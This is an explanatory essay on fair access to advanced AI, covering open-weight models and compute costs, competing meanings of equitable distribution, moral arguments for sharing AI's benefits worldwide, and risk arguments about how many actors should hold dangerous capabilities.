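# Fair Access to Advanced AI, and Whether Intelligence Is an Ordinary Commodity

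## What access to AI capability means, and what makes a good a commodity

Fair access to advanced AI is a problem in political philosophy and international policy. The question is whether countries and groups that do not build the most capable AI systems have a claim to use them, or at least to share in what those systems produce. The United Nations' AI Advisory Body wants AI's gains to spread more widely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, state the same aim, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) traces to OpenAI's charter and DeepMind's mission statement.

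A second argument is about what sort of good AI is. Companies charge by the unit for AI that can draft contracts, write software or read scans, roughly as a utility charges for electricity. The market may be able to distribute that ability the way it distributes wheat, or AI's effects on wealth and power may be too large for that.

### Capability, access, control and benefit

Imagine three health ministries. The first rents a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, and sends patient referrals over the internet to the company that runs it. The second runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. The third ministry uses no AI. It receives a yearly payment from a fund that distributes a share of AI companies' profits, and it spends the money on nurses.

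Each ministry gains something. A *benefit* is a material gain from AI, and a person can receive one without using an AI system, as the nurses' patients do. *Capability* is what an AI system can do for whoever directs it, and *access* is being able to use that capability in practice. The renting ministry and the ministry with the servers both have access, and the renting ministry probably has the stronger model. The ministry with the nurses has neither capability nor access.

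Control is a separate matter. It is the power to decide which version of a model runs, on what data, and when it stops, and renting a model gives little of it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) notes that hosted models spare users the cost of running the machines but leave them with limited say over updates and reliant on a connection that the provider controls. A government can also restrict what the provider sells abroad, as the United States did in June 2026. A model on local hardware stays the same until its owner changes it, and the owner depends on no outside party. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the advantage of local hosting. Between the two, a ministry can run open weights on rented cloud servers, which gives it control of the model but not the machines. Switzerland has gone furthest toward local control. According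 to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the code.

A country can spend a share of AI proceeds on nurses, but the money does not give it control over AI. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis judge that a share of the proceeds leaves recipients the most freedom in how they use it, but may do nothing for a country that wants to help develop the technology. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, published by Tech Policy Press, observes that international benefit-sharing schemes for genetic resources and outer space have rarely corrected imbalances of power.

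*Benefit sharing* means deliberate efforts to give other countries or groups a share of AI's gains, whether as resources such as computing power, access to finished systems, or money. Definitions differ on whether the sharing must be fair. Dennis and colleagues count any effort to speed up international access to AI's benefits, including an American export drive meant to win markets from China. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes fairness in its definition. The broader definition is more convenient here because it leaves open whether a given scheme is fair.

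### A free file and expensive machines

A model's weights are just a file of numbers produced by training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is free and about 1.56 terabytes, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), so it fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Making another copy costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from anyone who already has one.

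Running the file takes expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates that the hardware costs about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and compares the release to a three-star restaurant publishing its recipes for cooks who own 64 professional burners. In *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型*, 字母榜 (2026) estimates that the chips alone cost 25.6 million yuan. Part of the expense comes from the model's design, which uses only 16 of its 896 specialist sub-networks for each fragment of text but needs all 896 in fast memory.

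These figures describe a system that serves many users at once. The hosting company Northflank points out that Moonshot has not published a minimum. Smaller models need far less. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, runs on a machine with eight chips, which 字母榜 prices at 1.88 million yuan. A small ministry would do better to rent. 快刀青衣 estimates that using K3 as a service would cost a small or medium-sized business between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of yuan a month. Because the weights are public, more than one company can host K3, so the ministry could change supplier and keep the same model.

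The scarce resource, then, is *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models. It limits whether a country can use AI and how much it can use. Sharp and colleagues divide access to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, into availability, quality and quantity. Two ministries may have identical model weights, but one may have enough compute to run ten thousand agents and the other only ten. A model can also be available but not much help if it handles the local language badly or if nobody on the staff knows how to connect it to the records system.

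Quality varies with the supplier. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply most of the frontier models, while the strongest open-weight models come mainly from a much larger number of Chinese developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lag in days is only a loose measure of the *frontier premium*, the gap in usefulness between the best models and the open or cheap alternatives. A three-month lag may not matter to a clinic that sorts referrals, but it may matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have the newer model.

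### Commodities and other kinds of good

An *ordinary commodity* is an interchangeable good that may properly go to whoever pays the market price, and whose value to one buyer depends little on who else has it. Flour is an example, because a baker does not much care which mill it came from and can make the same bread with it whether or not the neighbours have any. The definition is partly economic and partly moral, so someone could agree that flour is interchangeable but deny that it may properly go to whoever pays.

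A *positional good* fails the condition about other buyers, because its value to the holder depends on having more of it, or a better version, than other people. A front-row seat, for example, is valuable because most of the audience sits further back.

A *strategic good* is an asset whose effects on national wealth or power are too large and too rivalrous for a government to leave to the market. In a cold country, for example, households buy natural gas like any other fuel, but the government keeps reserves and takes an interest in who owns the pipelines.

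Two more terms come up often in arguments about AI. A *general-purpose technology* is one that is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) takes this account from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. The standard example is electricity, which lit houses before it ran refrigerators and radios. A *public good*, in the economist's sense that the paper also uses, is one where one person's use leaves no less for others and where it is hard to keep anyone out. A street lamp is a public good in this sense, but a school is not, however much it benefits the public, because it has a limited number of desks and can keep people out.

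These categories overlap. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but households buy it much like a commodity, and a ministry of defence regards the grid as strategic. AI is even harder to classify, because its parts fall into different categories. Published weights are close to a public good, because copying them is nearly free and nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have it. Compute is not a public good, because a chip that is busy with one country's work cannot do another's, and its owner can refuse to rent it out. An AI service depends on compute, so it is not a public good either, even if the model's weights are published.

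### Four meanings of "equitable"

Almost everyone who writes about access wants it to be equitable, but "equitable" can refer to at least four standards that can lead to very different allocations. Suppose three countries are dividing 100 units of compute. The large, rich country has 60 million people and needs 20 units to run decent clinics and schools. The middle-income country has 30 million people and needs 25. The small, poor country has 10 million people and needs 20, a lot for its size, because it has few doctors and teachers and no compute of its own. The rich country supplied 80% of the money, chips and research behind the technology, the middle-income country 15% and the poor country 5%.

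| Standard | Large, rich country | Middle-income country | Small, poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, per person | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Equality, per country | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| Sufficiency (the other 35 units are free for any use) | at least 20 | at least 25 | at least 20 |
| Priority to the worst off (each person counts 1, 2 or 4 times, more in poorer countries) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Reward by contribution | 80 | 15 | 5 |

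Equality is harder to apply than it looks because it requires deciding whom to treat equally and what to equalise. Treating people equally gives the poor country 10 units, half of what it needs, while treating states equally gives it 33⅓. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the egalitarian rule is that groups whose members have equal moral claims should have equal expected *utility*, E(U | group 0) = E(U | group 1), where U is the good that a decision does them. Equal compute would satisfy that rule only if a unit did as much good in one country as in another. An older objection is that equality permits waste, since a split of 6, 3 and 1, with the other 90 units switched off, is as equal per person as 60, 30 and 10.

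*Sufficiency* is the standard that everyone should have enough, however unequal people are above that level. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) traces it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who proposed it in 1987 as an alternative to economic equality. Applying it requires a threshold. The newsletter essay *Artificial Intelligence for the few* uses one from United Nations work on digital services, which counts a service as affordable if it costs no more than 2% of national income per head. A $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT costs $240 a year, so it is affordable by this measure only where average income is at least $12,000. The standard is difficult to apply when there is not enough for everyone. With 50 units instead of 100, no division brings all three countries up to their thresholds. A planner who wanted as many people as possible to have enough would supply the two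 larger countries and leave the poorest with 5 units.

Priority to the worst off avoids that result because it gives more weight to gains for poorer people. It also avoids the waste, since switching off compute helps nobody. Its weakness is that the weights in the table, 1, 2 and 4, are arbitrary. A planner who chose 1, 1.1 and 1.2 would still give priority to the poor but would end up close to plain equality per person.

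Under reward by contribution, each country's share depends on which contributions count. If only money, chips and research count, the rich country takes 80 units. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would include many other contributors, such as the miners who dig the minerals, the teachers who sustain the stock of knowledge and the people who keep transport running, and each addition is likely to raise the poor country's share. They also distinguish claims with a cap from claims without one. A claim based on basic needs ends once those needs are met, while one based on the unfairness of being born in a poor country lasts as long as the inequality does. If claims are capped, the rich country may buy the 35 units left over under sufficiency.

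### Two separate questions

The first of the two questions is whether nations and groups have a claim to fair access to advanced AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a related but weaker claim, that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this from the mere opportunity to benefit and from a right to a say in how the technology is governed. The ministry with the nurses might receive everything this weaker claim requires and still have no access to advanced AI.

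The other question is whether intelligence sold as a service is an ordinary commodity or differs in kind from the goods that markets and states have distributed before. Its answer doesn't determine whether people are owed access, or vice versa. Among familiar goods, some ordinary ones are owed to everyone and some to no one, and the same is true of extraordinary ones.

| | Others have a claim to a share | Others have no such claim |
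|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary commodity** | Bread: shops sell it at the market price, and the state helps those who cannot pay | Office chairs: whoever wants one buys one |
| **Not an ordinary commodity** | A scarce vaccine in a pandemic: doses go by need, not by price | A fighter jet: the owner may refuse to sell, and perhaps should |

An ordinary commodity is a good that may properly go to whoever pays. Bread can be one even if everyone has a claim to enough money to buy it, because price can still decide who gets the next loaf.

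People who disagree about AI policy are often treating AI as different kinds of good without noticing. Clare and colleagues describe two obstacles to benefit sharing. One is that it may be redundant, because open models and falling prices already spread AI around the world. The other is that leading states regard AI capabilities as strategic assets and restrict their export. Both count against sharing schemes, but they rest on opposite views of AI, the first treating it as an ordinary commodity like bread or office chairs and the second as a strategic good like an export-controlled jet.

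Whether AI capability is an ordinary commodity affects what satisfying a claim to it would require. If it is, a country with a claim could accept money and spend it on AI or on something else it needs, such as nurses. If AI capability is positional, neither a payment nor a free copy of an older model may be enough, because the country lacks parity with whoever has the newest one.

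## Moral arguments that everyone should benefit from advanced AI

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, philosophers at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to build it. They use "advanced technology" to mean something that changes many parts of life and could do enormous good if people distribute and use it well. They expect AI to qualify, but concede that the claim may not apply if AI turns out to matter less. They also defend the claim only as *pro tanto*, meaning that it has real weight but other considerations could outweigh it in a particular case.

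All of this concerns what people have a claim to, and leaves open whether AI is an ordinary commodity.

They offer five arguments because they think no single one is enough. Each combines a moral premise, which could be true in a world without computers, with a factual premise about technology. The conclusion is always that people have a claim to benefit from advanced technology.

| Argument | Moral premise | Factual premise |
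|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Everyone has a right to the essentials of a decent life, such as food, health care and schooling | Advanced technology is necessary for supplying them, or is the best practical means |
| Beneficence | People who can do a great deal of good at little cost to themselves ought to do it | Developers can do so by spreading the gains from their technology |
| Birthplace | It is unfair that some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own | Birthplace has a huge effect on who is worse off, and technology can narrow the gap |
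| Shared knowledge | People who profit from a joint effort should give something back to the others in it | Developers profit from knowledge and work that people all over the world supply |
| Economic institutions | People who gain from unjust institutions, or have the power to help, should help to put the injustice right | The rules of the world economy are unjust, and technology is a powerful remedy |

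### Human rights and essential goods

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they saw access to science as necessary for economic development. The same article protects the interests of a discovery's author, so both sides of the dispute over access to AI can quote it. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, made the right binding on the states that ratified it. The United States, where most frontier AI developers are based, signed the covenant but has never ratified it.

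The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interprets the right broadly. In its *General comment No. 25* (2020), "benefits" include scientific knowledge itself as well as vaccines, fertilisers and instruments. States must work towards the right with all the resources they have, so a poor state may fulfil it gradually, and richer states should help with funding, training and affordable access. The legal basis for richer states' duty to help is fairly thin. Achermann and Besson explain in *International cooperation under the human right to science* that states explicitly recognised in the covenant that scientific cooperation brings benefits. The committee later took this to reinforce a general duty to cooperate.

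Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a shorter list of rights than the lawyers do, limited to basic needs and capabilities. How much technology these rights can justify depends on how necessary the technology is to securing them. On a strict test, a technology must be the only way to secure the right, as a particular drug may be in an epidemic. They accept that AI does not yet pass this test in most ordinary uses, though it might in forecasting extreme weather or coordinating an emergency response. They prefer a looser test, which requires only that the technology be the best feasible way to secure the right.

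The looser test is harder to pass than it sounds, because showing that AI is "best" means comparing it with the alternatives. A health ministry choosing between referral software and nurses would have to find out which saves more lives for the money, and the answer could differ between districts within a country. However, the rights themselves may come to require more. A minimally decent standard of health care depends on what medicine can do at the time, so if AI makes good diagnosis cheap, a clinic without it may one day fall below the minimum.

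The argument from basic needs applies only to people whose basic needs are unmet, and only until they are met, so it gives a well-paid office worker in Lyon no claim to benefit from advanced AI. Philosophers disagree more about who has to act. Many assign the duty to a person's own state and pass it on only if the state fails, first perhaps to richer countries and then to anyone else able to help, which could include an AI company. Others think everyone has the duty from the start but can choose how to fulfil it, so an AI company could pay for malaria nets instead of sharing its model.

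### Beneficence

In a 1972 essay about refugees from East Bengal, the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy their clothes, but nobody would accept that as an excuse for not helping. He concluded that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant, regardless of how far away the victim is or how many others could help.

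Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply similar reasoning to developers. A strict consequentialist, who thinks people must always bring about the best overall result, would reach their conclusion directly. Many people reject strict consequentialism as too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a milder principle, that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice should do it. This principle covers everyone and every kind of benefit, with no upper limit.

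Singer's principle is about preventing what is bad, and he says explicitly that it does not require anyone to promote what is good. It therefore doesn't establish that everyone should benefit from advanced AI. It would oblige a developer to help a clinic whose patients are dying, but not to supply a better spreadsheet assistant to a comfortable accountant. Someone can agree that we must rescue a child drowning in a pond, as in Singer's example, and still think that the duty stops once nobody is suffering.

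Cost is a further difficulty, since a frontier model costs far more than the muddied trousers of someone who wades in to save a drowning child. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the good it does, which could be vast. They acknowledge a rival view, which they attribute to the philosopher Richard Miller, that a large sacrifice remains large however much others gain from it.

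Separating the cost of building a model from the cost of sharing it narrows the disagreement. Sharing an existing model doesn't change what the developer spent on training it. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, though publishing them may reduce the developer's sales. Running the model for other people uses chips that could serve paying customers. The principle therefore applies most strongly to something like an older model that no longer earns much, and least to time on scarce chips. It is also weaker before a model exists, when the developer is still deciding whether to pay for one.

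### The luck of birthplace

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a high-income country, according to UNICEF figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. Neither child did anything to deserve the difference. Philosophers called *luck egalitarians* think such unchosen disadvantages are unjust and that people with good luck should help make outcomes fairer. Some assign this responsibility to states and international bodies, and others extend it to individuals and companies.

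The argument still applies after everyone has enough, for as long as unchosen inequality lasts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh regard it as global in scope, and it does compare everyone with everyone, but it does not give everyone a claim. A banker born in Zurich is already among the lucky, so the argument supports a transfer from the lucky to the unlucky better than it supports a benefit for all.

The argument that people's birthplace shouldn't determine whether they benefit from AI may not support making AI available to all on the same terms. A free model that reaches both a rich and a poor country could help the rich one more, because it has reliable electricity, fast internet and trained staff, and this would widen the gap between them. Someone who cares mainly about the effects of birthplace should want help aimed at the countries that are behind.

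An opponent can accept every fact about child mortality and still deny that luck creates duties. On one such view, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh associate with the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, people have to repair the wrongs they do, and nobody in Norway wronged a child in Chad by being born in Norway. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that people treat fairness as a reason for acting throughout ordinary life. That will not persuade a reader who thinks duties of fairness end at national borders, but they also argue that duties of justice can have other sources, including shared institutions.

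### The shared stock of knowledge

AI developers rely on mathematics they did not invent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh trace AI back to the logic of Leibniz and Boole, and describe science as a practice that has lasted for generations because people who use shared ideas also add to them. Developers should therefore contribute in return, at a minimum by publishing their research. Where publishing could enable serious harm, they can provide useful tools or services instead.

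A related argument appeals to the contributions of people alive now. An AI system depends on many people outside the company that builds it, from miners and taxpayers to the people whose writing is in the training data, and everyone who contributes to a joint product should benefit from it. Many of them have already received a wage, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments have been widespread or fair enough to give contributors all they are owed.

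In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick objects to reasoning of this kind by imagining neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns, a day each, to entertain the street. One resident has enjoyed the broadcasts but never asked for them. Nozick thinks this resident has no obligation to give up a day when his turn comes, because people cannot create a debt by handing out benefits that nobody requested.

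The reply is that developers, unlike passive listeners, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, which is more like recording the neighbours' broadcasts and selling them. This seems right but limited, and it is most convincing for people whose work the developer used directly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point out that Nozick was arguing against obligations that others may enforce by coercion. A developer might have a moral duty to give something back even if nobody may force it to.

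Some people, such as infants or the inhabitants of a remote island, seem to have contributed nothing to AI. One argument for including them is that the minerals in the chips belonged to humanity in common, so everyone should receive a return on them. This argument depends on a theory of ownership that many people reject. The more practical argument is that nobody can trace who contributed what, so the sensible policy is to let everyone benefit. That is a good reason not to separate contributors from non-contributors, but it does not show that the islanders contributed.

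Contributors keep a claim of this sort however rich they become, but a fair return on a small contribution may be small. Of the five arguments, this one is the closest to reward by contribution, and countries with many universities and engineers could use it to defend a larger share for themselves.

### Economic institutions and duties across borders

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members, a rule he named the *difference principle*. He applied it to a single state and its main institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) describes how Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge used his theory to argue against that limit. Pogge argued that people do not choose their nationality any more than their race or social class, so a theory under which class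 should not determine a person's prospects should treat nationality the same way. Beitz argued that if trade and politics already join countries in one cooperative scheme, the obligations that come with cooperation extend across borders.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that the world economy depends on cooperation, that its treaties and sanctions are coercive, and that it shapes the lives of people who cannot opt out. They also consider particular rules unjust, such as trade rules that protect industries in rich countries and the international practice of letting whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources. Their argument does not require the full difference principle, because a world with 650 million hungry people falls short of much weaker standards. In their view, the duty to put this right falls first on wealthy nations and those who gain most from global supply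 chains, and then on others who have the power to help. AI companies could be in either group.

Brian Barry, an early critic of Beitz, denied that trade is the kind of cooperation that creates duties of fair play. Prehistoric peoples traded pottery and weapons over long distances, he argued, without becoming members of one society with such duties. Modern trade, unlike prehistoric trade, is backed by courts and sanctions, so his comparison is weaker against an argument that also relies on coercion.

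Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) focuses more directly on coercion. Nagel holds that fellow citizens owe one another distributive justice because their state both forces its laws on them and acts in their name. No world government does this, so he concludes that claims of distributive justice end at the border. Beyond it, he leaves a humanitarian duty, "some minimal concern we owe to fellow human beings threatened with starvation" and similar disasters. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), defending global principles that are weaker than those inside a state but go beyond emergency relief.

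Course notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) point out that, on Nagel's view, a dictator's subjects might have a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy because they have less responsibility for their laws, which seems perverse. A similar problem could arise with AI. A country with no frontier developer has to live with other governments' export rules, which it had no part in writing. For Nagel, distributive justice does not apply partly because nobody makes those rules in the country's name, but many people would think that having no say makes its complaint stronger.

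Limiting Rawls's principles to a single country has critics on the right as well. The Mises Review (2005), a libertarian publication, concluded from Nagel's defence of the limit that Rawls's whole theory rests on an unfounded premise. A reader who finds the limit arbitrary can extend the principles to the whole world, as Beitz did, or reject them within countries too.

Rawls himself leaves the difference principle out of the eight principles for relations between societies that he lists in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argues that richer peoples must assist those whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent political order. Beyond that, he thinks some countries may be much richer than others without injustice. He also believes that a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and institutions. If so, a gift of technology might not change much.

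According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, Rawls did object to inequality between peoples when it has unjust effects on their relations, such as preventing them from negotiating treaties as equals. AI could create an inequality like that. A government with ten thousand capable agents to draft, check and model a trade agreement would have a large advantage over a government with none. So even a follower of Rawls has a reason to care about how AI is distributed among countries that are not poor.

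Writers on both sides accept some duty to people in desperate need abroad, but they disagree about what people above that level can claim from foreigners. The claim that everyone should benefit from advanced AI is therefore best supported as a limited duty to help people out of desperate need. For that purpose, AI has to be shown to compare well with other kinds of help, such as nurses, vaccines and cash.

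### Whether money would serve the poor better

Developers or governments could help poor people by sending them money and letting them decide whether they want AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give three reasons for concentrating on technology. First, aid money often comes with conditions and distortions. Second, technologies such as electricity and the steam engine have strongly influenced which countries prosper. Third, the large transfers of money that might make the world fairer are not happening, so technologists have more to do.

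Their main example is the mobile phone, and they cite research on fish markets in southern India and farm markets in Niger. This research shows that a technology can help poor people a great deal. But the studies measured the effects of phones without comparing them to the effects of giving people the same amount in cash. Most people also bought their phones, so the example supports cheap phones and higher incomes at least as well as it supports donated technology.

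The point about aid has a similar weakness, because it compares technology with badly designed government aid when the relevant alternative might be an unconditional payment to a household. Donated AI can also come with conditions, since the company that runs a model can change or withdraw it. As for the missing transfers, a company that can give away its service could instead sell it and give away the money.

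A better argument for giving AI itself is that a service does more good than money when it is worth more to the recipient than it costs the supplier. This can be true even if the recipient values the service at less than its price. Suppose a subscription sells for $240 a year, costs the company $40 to provide, and is worth $100 to a schoolteacher who can't afford it. For the same $40, the company could make her $100 better off with a free subscription or $40 better off with cash. If the subscription were worth only $25 to her, she should get the cash.

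This advantage shrinks when chips are scarce. If the company has to turn away a paying customer to serve the teacher, giving her the subscription costs it nearly $240, and she would be much better off with the money.

This objection concerns how to satisfy the central claim and doesn't refute it, because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count money as a material benefit. They mention a trust that would distribute part of AI's returns to everyone alive as one way to provide it. The best method will vary, and money is a poor substitute when a country needs a particular system that the developer, or the developer's government, refuses to sell.

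### Whether inventors and investors have earned exclusive returns

Nozick gives inventors a strong defence. He starts from the idea that people own themselves and their labour, and argues that they can come to own other things if this leaves nobody worse off than if those things had remained unowned. This condition is called the *Lockean proviso*, after John Locke. Nozick's example is a medical researcher who makes a new drug and sells it only on his own terms. The patients he turns away are no worse off than if he had never made it, and his use of the ingredients does not stop anyone else from getting them. An AI company that chooses its customers could make the same argument.

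The comparison is weaker for AI because advanced chips, unlike the researcher's chemicals, are scarce. If a few companies buy so many chips that a university hospital cannot get any, other people do lose something.

G. A. Cohen (1985), in *Nozick on Appropriation*, attacked Nozick's test. Suppose two people live off land that neither owns. One of them fences it all in, organises the work better and pays the other slightly more than he used to make, keeping most of the gain. The second person is no worse off than before, so the arrangement passes Nozick's test. But he could have done much better if he had fenced the land himself, or if the two had owned it jointly. Cohen saw no reason to compare private ownership only with no ownership.

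His point fits AI rather well. Open-weight models are close enough behind the leaders that the technology would still exist without any one company's model. Another firm or a public consortium might soon have built something similar and offered better terms. A developer's work still has value, but this makes it hard to credit one company with all of the benefit.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask, more basically, how one party can place everyone else under a duty to keep out by inventing something or fencing it off. This is harder to explain when many people contributed to the invention. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors and investors should get a fair return, and that large contributors may deserve more than small ones, but they reject a right to *exclusive* benefit.

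Few people would defend an absolute right to keep the benefits of advanced AI to oneself, because a company has to let its customers benefit if it wants to be paid. The practical dispute is about how much everyone else should get. The central claim is only that this should be "something significant", so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a free chatbot is enough.

Incentives matter for inventions that do not exist yet, because investors who expect to give away a product may never fund it, leaving nothing to share. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts that patents encourage research, but says they also steer money away from unprofitable problems, such as the diseases of poor countries, and can prevent people from getting essential medicines. One remedy it suggests is to reward successful research in a way that does not depend on later sales.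 Another is the compulsory licence, which lets other firms make a patented drug without the owner's consent. Such a licence would do less for a closed AI model, because permission to use the model is of little help without its weights.

The incentive objection is therefore mainly about how a scheme is designed. It is a strong objection to requiring developers to hand over each new model immediately, but a much weaker one to giving away old models or serving people who would never have been customers.

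### From a claim to benefit to a claim to access

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define a material benefit as a good or service that a person can actually enjoy. A theoretical opportunity is not enough, so a free chatbot provides no material benefit to the two billion people without internet access. But the benefit can come through an intermediary or as money, such as when a health ministry spends its share of AI profits on nurses.

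People who should benefit from advanced AI have a claim to access it only if they can't get the benefit nearly as well in another way. That depends on the use. A country can receive flood warnings from a foreign forecaster without running the model itself, but its scientists can't do research with AI unless they have access to it. Even then, the argument justifies only enough access for that research, not necessarily as much as the United States has.

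If AI capability were a positional good, it would follow that access should be equal. Whether it is one depends on what kind of good AI is, which none of the five arguments establishes.

Another argument could start from equality between people. Adam Smith observed that in the Britain of his day, people needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to appear in public without shame. In a footnote, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that access to technology may now play a similar role in allowing people to meet as equals. For this to apply to AI, life without it would have to be humiliating or disabling, as life without a phone number or bank account already is in many places. The argument would then support access to whatever is customary, which rises as other people get more, but it would not support equal access, just as people in Smith's Britain did not need a shirt as fine as a duke's.

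A claim to control AI is even further from a claim to benefit from it. A country can have excellent access to a model that a foreign company may alter or switch off, so a claim to control has to rest on something besides the model's usefulness. One possible basis is that nobody should have to live at another party's mercy, an argument Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list but do not develop. Another is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this is probably true of many advanced technologies, but they keep it separate from the claim to benefit.

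The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does not separate sharing in scientific advancement from participating in it. It notes that the English text of Article 27 uses "share", while the French, Spanish and Russian texts use the verb "participate". On its reading, everyone has a right to take part in science and in decisions about its direction, and states should ensure equal access to scientific applications, especially those that people need in order to enjoy other rights. It also sets a standard of quality that refers to the most advanced science available at the time. These provisions come much closer to a claim on frontier models than any of the five arguments do, but they give people a say in the direction of science, not ownership or control of a particular system.

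The committee also allows states to limit the right. A state has to set any limit in law, aim it at the general welfare and choose the least restrictive measure that would work. A government that withheld a dangerous model from foreigners could meet that standard, but it would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

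## Safety and concentrated power as reasons for and against restricting access

The most obvious reason to deny someone access to advanced AI is danger, since a model that helps one biologist design a drug may help another design a pathogen. On this view, each additional user makes a disaster more likely. Opponents reply that whoever decides who may use AI gains power over everyone who depends on it. Both arguments are mainly about whether nations and groups have a claim to access, but they also have some bearing on what sort of good AI is, because a capability too dangerous to sell to everyone who can pay is not an ordinary commodity.

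### More actors, more chances of disaster

Suppose that every actor with a dangerous capability, whether a person, a company or a state, has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster with it. One actor avoids disaster with probability 0.99. If the actors are independent, all *n* of them avoid it with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For an individual risk *p*, the chance of at least one disaster is therefore

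1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* = 1%, this comes to about 5% for 5 actors, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. But for any *p* above zero, the overall risk grows with the number of actors, so a precaution that is good enough for 5 may be far too weak for 500.

The formula assumes the actors fail independently. Fifty hospitals that run the same model may share a flaw, so either all of them fail or none does. In that extreme case, the yearly chance of a disaster stays at 1%, but the disaster is fifty times as large.

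Another assumption, probably the least realistic, is that every actor poses the same risk. Suppose that 49 of the 50 actors are careful, with a risk of 0.1% each, and the last is reckless, with a risk of 10%. The chance of a disaster is then about 14%. Excluding the reckless actor reduces it to about 5%, while excluding 40 of the careful ones reduces it only to about 11%. Screening can therefore reduce the risk more than keeping the group small, if someone can identify the reckless actor.

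Finally, the formula leaves out any help that wider access gives to defenders. For 50 actors to pose no more total risk than 5, that help would have to cut each actor's risk from 1% to 0.1%. That might happen in computer security, where one patch can protect every machine that installs it. It is harder to imagine in biology, where someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

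### When one decision is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how harm can come from a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each of them can take some step that affects the rest, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, the one person who most overestimates its value may still take it, and the larger the group, the more likely this becomes. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

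In the paper's model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the step plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, an agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%. As the group grows, the average of their estimates becomes more accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to overstate the step's value by more.

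Publishing a model's weights works the same way. Any developer with a sufficiently capable model can do it, and nobody can recall the file afterwards. If twenty developers decide not to publish and one does, the weights are public. Because open-weight models are only slightly behind closed ones, a cautious developer may delay the spread of a capability without preventing it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies. The agents can pool what they know, or each can demand a higher estimate before acting alone. In one example, four agents should act only on an estimate of at least 1, although a single agent could act on any estimate above zero. The agents can also bind themselves to a vote or a common rule. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California,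 the following year.

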